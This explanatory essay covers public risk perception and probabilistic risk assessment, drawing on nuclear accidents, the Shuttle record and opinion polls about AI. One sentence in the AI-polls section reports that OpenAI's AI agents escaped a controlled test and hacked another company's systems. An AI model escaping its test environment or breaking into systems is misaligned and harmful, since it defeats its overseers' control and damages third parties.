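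The ratings also help explain why small accidents in dreaded technologies cause such alarm. Slovic and colleagues found that people judged an accident more serious when they took it as a warning of similar or worse ones to come. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, one industry source complained that the public reaction had cost as much as $500 billion, though the accident might not have physically hurt anyone. But even a harmless accident can discredit a low estimate of a technology's risk.

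### Liking a technology

People who oppose nuclear power tend to think it has low benefits as well as high risks. One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the benefits and the risks of a technology by their general feeling about it. If they like the technology, they judge it useful and safe.

Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested how judgments of a technology's risks and benefits affect each other in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, students rated the risks and benefits of various technologies, some of them under time pressure. The hurried students were more inclined to rate low-risk technologies as highly beneficial, as one would expect if they had less time to consider each question separately. In another experiment, people read a passage describing either the risks or the benefits of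 nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risk as lower, even though the passage contained no information about risk.

Some of this could be sensible inference. A reader might suppose that an industry competent enough to deliver large benefits can also prevent accidents. That would explain the effect of the passages better than the effect of time pressure, so the affect heuristic probably accounts for at least part of the result. The 1978 study and its repeat found no relation between average risk and average benefit, but different people rated the two, so the studies couldn't show whether a person's judgment of one affects their judgment of the other.

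Good news about a product's usefulness can make it seem less risky even when it is no safer, which makes claims of safety harder to judge. For the same reason, an enthusiastic developer may sincerely believe a low estimate of the risk.

### What comes easily to mind

The availability heuristic is psychologists' term for judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. It usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but news coverage distorts it. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to judge how common various causes of death were, people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide was more common than death from diabetes.

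People can't recall an accident that has never happened, and they are poor at noticing what is missing from a list. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and judged how complete it was. Some saw the full diagram and others saw one with half the causes removed, but both groups judged their diagrams about equally complete. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did little better. If mechanics overlook missing causes in a machine they repair every day, the designers of a new technology may well overlook ways it could fail.

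But people can imagine an accident that has never happened. Slovic and colleagues thought that nuclear disasters were especially easy to picture, while hardly anyone could check how likely they were, and that this blurred the difference between possible and probable. Availability therefore doesn't imply that people will generally ignore unprecedented disasters. They are likely to ignore a disaster that nobody has described to them, but they may overestimate the chance of one they have seen in a film.

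Overrating a danger can also kill people, because avoiding a dreaded risk usually means taking another one. After the hijackings of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the following year with the pattern of earlier years and estimated that about 1,500 more people had died than expected, roughly six times the number of passengers on the four hijacked planes. The road deaths are recorded, but the share caused by fear is an inference, since longer airport queues and other changes could also have led people to drive. Travellers in October 2001 also couldn't know that no more hijackings would follow.

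### Counting victims

People dread technologies that kill many at once, but they are often insensitive to how many. In a 1992 study by Desvousges and colleagues, people said how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Researchers call this insensitivity to the size of a harm scope insensitivity or scope neglect. It is different from probability neglect, which is insensitivity to how likely a harm is.

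Kahneman's explanation is that people respond to a mental picture of one typical victim, such as an exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, which stays the same however many birds there are. Other researchers have found that payments do rise with the number of victims, but much less than proportionally. The bird study was also a survey about hypothetical payments for wildlife, so it would be rash to assume that people care no more about 200,000 human deaths than about 2,000.

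Still, the same thing seems to happen with human disasters. Slovic and colleagues remark that people who strongly dislike mass fatalities may be no more moved by a plane crash that kills 500 than by one that kills 300. People may class a technology as "catastrophic" once it can kill a crowd, then worry little more about it as the possible death toll grows. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people regard any nuclear war as an utter disaster, and so fail to distinguish a war that would kill millions from one that would kill a thousand times as many and might destroy humanity's future.

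### Are the experts right?

Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue in *Risk Within Reason* that society often puts too much weight on unlikely but conspicuous risks, such as terrorism and trace carcinogens, and on frontier technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate. They think it does too little about the risks from cars and diet. If they are right, officials who follow public fears will spend money on small risks when it could save more lives elsewhere. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) questions this view in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, though she grants that most premature deaths do not occur in collective disasters.

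Slovic and colleagues offer a more favourable view of the public. They point out that lay people can estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but their risk ratings also depend on other things, such as the threat to future generations. On this view, lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, and correcting their death estimates won't change their minds.

A difficulty with this defence is that participants in the 1978 study were told to consider the risk of dying, so anyone who followed the instructions should have left fairness and consent out of the rating. Perhaps participants ignored the instruction because they cared about more than deaths, or perhaps dread changed their beliefs about how many people would die. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

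I think it helps to take the objections one at a time.

 

Someone who lives beside a nuclear plant and gets little from it can fairly demand a lower risk than the plant's owners would accept for themselves. That is a claim about consent and fairness, so a low death rate doesn't refute it. But if the same person says the plant will probably melt down within a year, that is a factual claim and may be wrong. Strong dread doesn't support either claim, though it may be a sign of a good reason the person hasn't yet put into words.

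Experts also make mistakes when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers claimed, and their errors independent, this would happen only once in 128 times. Experts therefore deserve more trust on car crashes, where they have death counts to work from, than on catastrophes that nobody has seen.

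### Public fears about AI

Americans worried about AI well before the incidents of summer 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 71% feared that AI could permanently eliminate too many jobs and 77% feared that people could use it to cause political chaos (*US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*, The Daily Star). In a Gallup survey reported that October, nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years (*Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*, Semafor, 2025).

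In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times, in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*, called this the highest share since pollsters began asking the question in March. But a poll of that size has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the rise could be due to chance. Support for caution was much clearer, with 55% saying it would be good to slow AI development and 13% saying it would be bad.

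In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. One-third saw a high risk of human extinction, but it isn't clear what probability they had in mind. Someone might call a 5% chance of extinction "high" and a 5% chance of losing a job "low", because these words can reflect how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is.

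None of these polls used the nine scales, so we can't use them to compare AI with nuclear power on dread or unfamiliarity. Some answers do suggest that lack of control is a large part of the worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, which found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using AI to harm others. Consent may matter too, since opposition to data centres was stronger when people were asked about their own communities.

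Familiarity is harder to judge because many people use AI for everyday tasks, but the catastrophes they hear about have no precedent. A single rating for "AI" would mix a familiar product with an unfamiliar danger. In the October poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but 57% said it was bad for society. A simple version of the affect heuristic, in which one overall feeling determines every judgment, doesn't predict that split. The party differences fit the heuristic better. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call AI good for society and less likely to see a high risk of extinction (24% compared with 40%), but party loyalty could also explain both answers.

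Some critics fear that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harms it already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

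This is good evidence that an individual can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time, so months of attention to one danger could still displace another. The experiments also took place before the incidents of 2026, and extinction was then a more remote subject for most readers. But the October 2026 poll shows the same ordering: about twice as many people saw a high risk of job losses as of extinction.

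## Listing the ways a system can fail and calculating the odds

In the 1970s, engineers told Americans that reactors were safer than cars. Large commercial reactors had run without a meltdown for only a few hundred reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), which was far too short a record to prove a very low risk. So the engineers calculated the odds by listing the sequences of failures that could end in disaster, estimating the chance of each step and combining the results. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

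### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the method its standard definition of risk. Anyone who asks "what is the risk?" is really asking what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Each answer has a scenario s, a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Multiplying p by x on each line and adding the results gives the expected loss. The list also shows differences between dangers that have the same expected loss, such as the two hazards in the farm game, and lets a reader look up the chance of losing at least a given amount.

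But the method covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. Garrick later wrote that the criticism that stood out most was that the assessments are incomplete.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts build the list with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a loss of cooling water, and works backward to its possible causes.

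An imaginary reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the fuel alone. A fault tree for one pump might list a broken motor (5 in 10,000 attempts to start it), a stuck valve (3 in 10,000) and a maintenance crew that left the pump switched off (2 in 10,000). Any one of these faults disables the pump, so the analyst joins them with an "or" and adds their probabilities, which gives 1 in 1,000. (Adding slightly overcounts, because two faults can occur together, but the error is trivial with numbers this small.) Cooling fails only if both pumps fail, so the analyst joins the two pump failures with an "and" and multiplies their probabilities. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 1,000,000.

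The event tree supplies the occasions on which the reactor needs its pumps. Say a pipe bursts once in 100 years and the outside power supply fails once in 10 years, and that in either case the fuel melts if both pumps fail. The analyst multiplies along each path and then adds the paths:

(1/100 × 1/1,000,000) + (1/10 × 1/1,000,000) = about 1 in 9 million per year

If the building around the reactor then fails to contain the radioactivity in one meltdown in ten, the chance of a large release is about 1 in 90 million per year. Nobody could check that figure by watching reactors, but engineers can test motors and valves thousands of times and use the tree to turn those results into an estimate for an accident that has never happened.

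### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 to get the odds that both pumps fail assumes that one pump's failure doesn't change the odds of the other failing. This is rarely true of two identical pumps in the same building. They may share a power supply or a design flaw, or the same technician may leave both switched off. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

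Suppose 5% of a pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other pump. The chance of losing both this way is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Separate failures that coincide add less than 1 in 1,000,000. Both pumps therefore fail together about 1 time in 20,000, roughly 50 times as often as the simple multiplication gave. This raises the chance of a melt to about 1 in 180,000 per year.

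The analyst can still multiply, but the second number should be the chance that the other pump fails given that the first has already failed. Here that chance is about 5%, not 0.1%.

| Identical pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |

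A third pump would add almost no safety in practice, although a calculation that treats the pumps' failures as independent makes the system a thousand times safer. Replacing one of the two pumps with a different design that has its own power supply would help more. If that cut shared failures to 1% of each pump's failures, both pumps would fail about 1 time in 91,000.

The shared fraction is also the hardest number for engineers to measure. Recording 20 failures of a pump takes about 20,000 attempts to start it, and even then, if the true share is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 failures will be shared.

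A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 showed how a common cause can defeat a reactor's safeguards. Builders had broken the rules on keeping the cables of different safety systems apart, so one fire disabled systems that should have backed each other up. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it the most serious accident until then at an American commercial reactor of the usual water-cooled type. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves. Their only source of fresh cooling water was a pump designed for another job that was too small to keep up for long. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

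### The Reactor Safety Study

When the fire broke out, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was close to finishing the first full-scale assessment of this kind. The US Atomic Energy Commission had started the project in 1972, and it took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety experts, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

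The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project and published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers often call WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to the 100 they expected to be running in the United States by about 1980. They screened thousands of accident sequences, then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with different weather conditions and numbers of people nearby, which gave 140,000 combinations.

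They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They expected most melts to be mild for the public, with less than one death and less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. These were their estimates for the worse ones:

| Deaths soon after the accident | Chance per year, one reactor | Chance per year, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3,000,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
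| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A short Executive Summary presented the results to the public and noted that the last figure in the table was also the chance that a meteor would strike an American population centre and kill 1,000 people. This comparison became the study's most famous, and it misled readers in at least two ways.

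It counted only people who would die soon after the accident. For an accident with a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year, the table implies fewer than ten such deaths. Elsewhere in the summary, the team predicted that such an accident could cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. These people would have cancer even though, as the team noted, doctors would struggle to detect the increase among the 17,000 cancers normally expected each year in the exposed population.

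The comparison also drew attention away from the chance of a meltdown. With 100 reactors, a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 per reactor becomes 1 in 200 overall, or about a 14% chance of at least one meltdown in 30 years. The summary gave the yearly figure, but a reader who remembered only the meteor comparison would have been astonished by a meltdown in 1979, even though it was unlikely but hardly incredible by Rasmussen's numbers.

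### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its Executive Summary. The NRC responded in July 1977 by setting up a review under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (NRC, 1979). His group of seven included past critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis and colleagues accepted the method. They argued that event trees and fault trees only apply logic, so it makes no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. They also thought the study gave the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. But Rasmussen's team had said their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and the reviewers were sure this range was too narrow, though they declined to offer a better one.

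They could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. The team had often borrowed cautious assumptions from regulators and given operators little credit for improvising, which would make the estimate too high. But it had also handled common-cause failures badly and might have missed some accident sequences, which would make the estimate too low. Lewis agreed with an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but impossible to check.

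His group's harshest criticism was of the team's calculation for control rods, which operators insert to stop the nuclear reaction. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and the chance for one rod was about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. If one in every hundred rod failures also disables the other two rods, the chance is 1 in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these figures, so they multiplied the two and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion.

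An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They called the lower figure absurd because it ruled out common causes altogether. They also said that nothing justified treating the two figures as equally far from the truth. They preferred to give only a range when the data could not support a single number.

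Inspectors at a reactor in Germany had found its whole shutdown system out of order during a test, one such failure in 659 reactor-years. At that rate, if a monthly test would leave a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the system would be unavailable about 6 times in 100,000 when operators needed it, four to five times the study's estimate.

The reviewers also noted that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for averages. When an estimate is uncertain by some factor in either direction, the average is higher than the median, because the high possibilities raise it more than the low ones reduce it. If the probability follows the bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale that Rasmussen's team favoured, with a 90% chance of lying within a factor of five of the median, the average is 1.6 times the median. If the range is instead a factor of ten, the average is 2.7 times the median.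 So understating the uncertainty also understates the expected loss, even when the median is right.

Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added a negligible amount to the total risk, but the reviewers were unconvinced. They disagreed among themselves about how much the team might have left out. Some thought that unlisted sequences could multiply the risk by a small number at most, because hardly any had appeared in several hundred reactor-years. Others had what the group called "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

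In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which relied on critiques from the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's results were too optimistic by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were more likely to be pessimistic.

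### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but stuck open, so cooling water drained away. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The emergency pumps came on, but other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the flow. Part of the core melted.

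A fault tree for "no emergency cooling water" would normally include broken pumps, stuck valves and lost power. In this accident the pumps worked, but people turned them down for what seemed a good reason. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) says that the accident became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which Rasmussen's team had left out when they estimated the chance of losing emergency cooling.

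Analysts distinguish errors of omission, such as skipping a step in a procedure, from errors of commission, in which someone does the wrong thing. Omissions are easy to include in a tree because the procedure lists the steps, but there is no such list of wrong things someone might do. Benjamin and colleagues note that analysts don't usually model errors of commission, and that such errors led to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

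Lewis and his colleagues had partly anticipated this problem, warning that operators could make an accident much worse or much better in ways that are hard to analyse. But they thought the study had probably underrated how much operators would help. That was reasonable after Browns Ferry, where the staff saved the reactor by improvising. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators intervened and defeated a safeguard that was working, so a single probability of "operator error" can't describe both accidents.

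The accident did little damage outside the plant, as Rasmussen's team had predicted for most core meltdowns. It is therefore stronger evidence against their list of accident sequences than against their estimates of the harm.

### What the analyst leaves outside

Every assessment leaves some events out, which in effect gives them a probability of zero. Sometimes analysts openly exclude events such as sabotage or war, but more often the exclusion is hidden in an assumption. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that assessments of individual nuclear plants assumed that ageing was harmless and that the steel vessel around the core could not fail, although embrittled steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. It also objected that they assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

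TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast, had based the plant's defences on an assumed maximum tsunami height. In 2008 an internal calculation produced a much higher figure. The calculation depended on a disputed assumption about where a great earthquake could strike, but it showed that the assumed maximum was in doubt. TEPCO had not raised the defences to match by 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power supply. The backup diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the generators or the electrical panels they relied on, and three reactors melted down.

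An assumption like this can make the calculated chance of failure far too low. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 10 years and has two independent generators that each fail 1 time in 100. The tree gives a total loss of power once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood rises above the assumed maximum and disables everything. The true chance is then about 1 in 1,000 per year, a hundred times the calculated one. Adding a third generator would cut the calculated chance to 1 in 10 million per year but hardly change the true one.

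In 1978, Lewis and his colleagues listed floods and tsunamis, along with fires, earthquakes and human error, as common causes of failure, meaning events that may make all the copies of a safeguard fail together. They argued that the main protection is therefore to prevent or withstand the event itself. For a coastal plant, that means keeping the water out or putting some of the backup power where water can't reach it.

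Benjamin and colleagues use "unknown and underappreciated" risks to mean scenarios that an assessment omits or rates far too low. They class Fukushima as a known risk because a single accident can't rule out bad luck. That reasoning is statistically fair, but TEPCO's own calculation is separate evidence, and it suggests that the risk was underappreciated. A known risk can do as much damage as an unknown one if someone sets the limit wrongly.

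### Accidents that nobody listed

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any amount of care would make such lists complete. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to disaster. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with too little slack for anyone to stop and work out what is wrong. In a system with both properties, he thought, small faults will eventually combine into an accident that nobody had imagined. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

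Arithmetic gives this argument some force. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that could interact, and more than 166 million groups of three. Lewis and his colleagues thought that a real reactor might have billions of possible paths from an initial fault to a final outcome. Analysts have to keep the few that look important, and the stuck valve and misleading light at Three Mile Island would not have looked important to everyone. A new safeguard also adds parts, and so adds interactions. (A reactor's designers can at least name its parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, think that engineers can adapt these trees to AI, but say that AI risk modelling is "still in its infancy".)

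The best-known reply came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run complex, fast-moving systems with very few serious accidents. They found that people there trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes. In an emergency, the person who knew most could take charge regardless of rank. If the researchers are right, a good crew can catch dangerous combinations of failures that the designers never listed.

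Accident records can't easily settle this dispute. A long run without accidents wouldn't refute Perrow's claim, because he never said how soon to expect one. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, and 30 safe years barely distinguish a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 10,000 one. Carrier crews also land aircraft so often that they quickly learn from small mistakes, whereas most reactor operators will never see a core melt.

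The two positions are fairly compatible, because good organisation can make accidents much rarer without making the analyst's list complete. Perrow's point matters more for someone judging a calculated probability, because the calculation can include only the combinations on the list. He offers no way to estimate how much the missing combinations add, though, so his argument is a reason to distrust a very low total but not to believe any particular higher one.

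### Ranking the weak points

An assessment can be useful even when its total is unreliable. If the analyst has overestimated the probability of every sequence by the same factor, the sequences are still ranked correctly, and engineers can use the ranking to decide what to fix first. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to the chance of a melt in one type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected reactors.

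The team also identified human errors, small leaks of cooling water and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) as important sources of risk. Lewis and his colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Six months later, all three occurred together in the accident at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had not described that accident in full, but anyone who set priorities by their ranking would have been working on the right problems.

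The ranking depends on the assumption that errors affect all the sequences alike, which common causes violate. Suppose an analyst compares the two emergency pumps with a single valve that fails 1 time in 100,000. If the pumps fail independently, the valve is ten times as dangerous as the pumps. If 1% of pump failures are shared, the two are about equally dangerous, and if 5% are shared, the pumps are five times as dangerous as the valve. An analyst who doesn't know the shared fraction can repeat the calculation with several values and see which weaknesses stay near the top of the ranking. Those are worth fixing first, whatever the total probability of failure.

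## Checking the calculated odds against the record

An engineer can rank a system's weak points without a reliable estimate of the total risk, but someone deciding whether to put a crew aboard needs that estimate too. One way to check it is to compare it with what has happened so far.

### The managers and the engineers

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, during the Shuttle program's 25th flight, and all seven people aboard died. Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

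Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied earlier rocket flights and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman noted that this count included the first few flights of new designs, and suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. He thought careful inspection and choice of parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each Shuttle launch used two solid rockets, so the risk per launch was double the risk per rocket.

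NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Their objection has some merit, because engineers do take more care when lives depend on a rocket. But the crewed flights they preferred as a comparison provided very little evidence. Although no crew had died in flight, Americans had made only 31 crewed spaceflights before the Shuttle.

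### The rule of three

The chance of n safe flights in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks as the risk per flight, p, grows. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the run, statisticians often look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Unless n is very small, the answer is close to 3/n, so people call this the rule of three. Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle had made 24 safe flights, and 3/24 is 12.5% (the exact answer is 11.7%). Its record was therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. The 31 earlier crewed flights were compatible with a risk of up to about 9%. To support a figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for more than 800 years.

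The 12% means that if the risk were any higher, a run of 24 safe flights would happen less than one time in 20. It is not an estimate of the risk, and it doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the risk is lower. The same run would be likely under much lower risks. It had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a 99.98% chance if the managers were, so it did little to help anyone choose between them. Once the failure of the 25th flight is included, the evidence favours the engineers' figure over the managers' by nearly 800 to 1.

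### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to get a single estimate from a short record, which is to add one to the number of failures, add two to the number of trials, and divide the first sum by the second. After 24 safe flights, the estimated chance of failure on the next is 1/26, or about 4%. After Challenger, it is 2/27, or about 7%.

| Safe uses in a row | Highest risk the run allows (95%) | Laplace's estimate |
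|---|---|---|
| 24 (Shuttle before Challenger) | 12% | 3.8% |
| 31 (earlier American crewed flights) | 9% | 3.0% |
| 87 (Shuttle between its two losses) | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.00033% |

The formula assumes that, before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With no trials at all, it gives a 50% chance of failure, which is pessimistic for a rocket and absurdly high for a power station. Starting instead from Ullian's record, weighted as one failure in 25 flights, gives an estimate of 1/49, or about 2%, after 24 safe flights. The starting assumption matters less as the record gets longer, but people usually argue about the odds while the record is still short.

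Both rules also assume that every flight carries the same risk and that flights are independent. NASA launched Challenger in colder weather than any earlier Shuttle, so the 24 warmer launches before it were weaker evidence about the risk that morning than the rules suggest.

### Thirty years of Shuttle estimates

The Shuttle is unusually useful for testing these methods because analysts kept recalculating its risk. Benjamin and colleagues list several of these estimates, and the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* adds two that the company Science Applications made for NASA.

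| When | Who made the estimate | Chance of a loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, relying more on data | about 1 in 35 |
| By 1986 | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| By 1986 | Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Just after Challenger | Science Applications | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | NASA, limited assessment | 1 in 131 |
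| About 1995 | Science Applications, updated | 1 in 248 |
| 1998 | NASA, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | NASA, full assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. If the true chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of two or more losses over the programme would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000 per flight, it would have been about one in a million.

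In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) adjusted NASA's latest risk model, which included everything engineers had learned from both accidents, to estimate the Shuttle's risk at earlier milestones. The estimated risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the programme, but it barely improved during the first 25 flights.

Published figures for those early flights differ. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites Hamlin's paper for a risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 near the end of the program. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a Florida Today story that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16.

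Ejection seats probably explain the difference. The first four flights carried only two astronauts, who had ejection seats. The accident scenarios that Orr takes from Hamlin's paper for the first flight also require the seats to fail. A later NASA paper, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists disabling the seats among the changes that raised the risk. So 1 in 12 would be the risk with working seats and 1 in 9 the risk without them, and the newspaper would have applied the 1 in 9 figure to all nine flights. This is an inference, and NASA may also have revised its numbers between the story in February 2011 and the paper that September. Either figure is about 10,000 times the managers' estimate.

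The reconstruction is itself a calculation, made by people who knew the outcome. It implies about 2.5 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but there was only one. At those odds, one loss or none would happen about 27% of the time, so the record is consistent with a risk near 1 in 10 per flight, but also with 1 in 25.

Weatherwax had put the odds at 1 in 35 just over two years before Challenger, and Ullian's count of old rockets would have ruled out anything like 1 in 100,000. John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair if he meant the particular faults that destroyed the two Shuttles, but not if he meant the odds.

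### Multipliers for what the analyst missed

Benjamin and colleagues used the reconstruction to estimate how much of the Shuttle's risk a careful analyst could have calculated before the accidents. The full model included high chances of failure from the solid rocket motors and from debris striking the Shuttle during ascent, because these had caused the two losses. To estimate this known risk, one of the team replaced those chances with the much lower values that applied after NASA's repairs and left the rest of the model unchanged. The actual risk was about five times the known risk just before Challenger, and about three times before the 87th flight.

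If the actual risk before Challenger was 1 in 10, a thorough assessment at the time would therefore have given about 1 in 50. That estimate would have been too low by a factor of five, while the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of 10,000. Most of the managers' error can't have come from hidden dangers, because a competent calculation would have removed it. The 1 in 50 is rough, though, because the values the team substituted describe the repaired Shuttle and are only a guess at what an analyst in 1986 would have used.

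Nobody had made risk assessments for older rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated each rocket's failure rate from the number of launches it took to accumulate ten failures. The American Atlas had its first ten failures in 19 flights, a rate of 53%, and later became much more reliable. They attributed a fall of about 1.6 times in the failure rate to ordinary reductions in risks that engineers already understood, and the remaining threefold fall to engineers finding and fixing faults they had missed or underrated.

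| System | Early risk as a multiple of known risk | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz | about 10 | Soviet rockets, built under extreme time pressure |
| Shuttle before Challenger | about 5 | New design, significant time pressure |
| Atlas | about 3 | New design, moderate time pressure |
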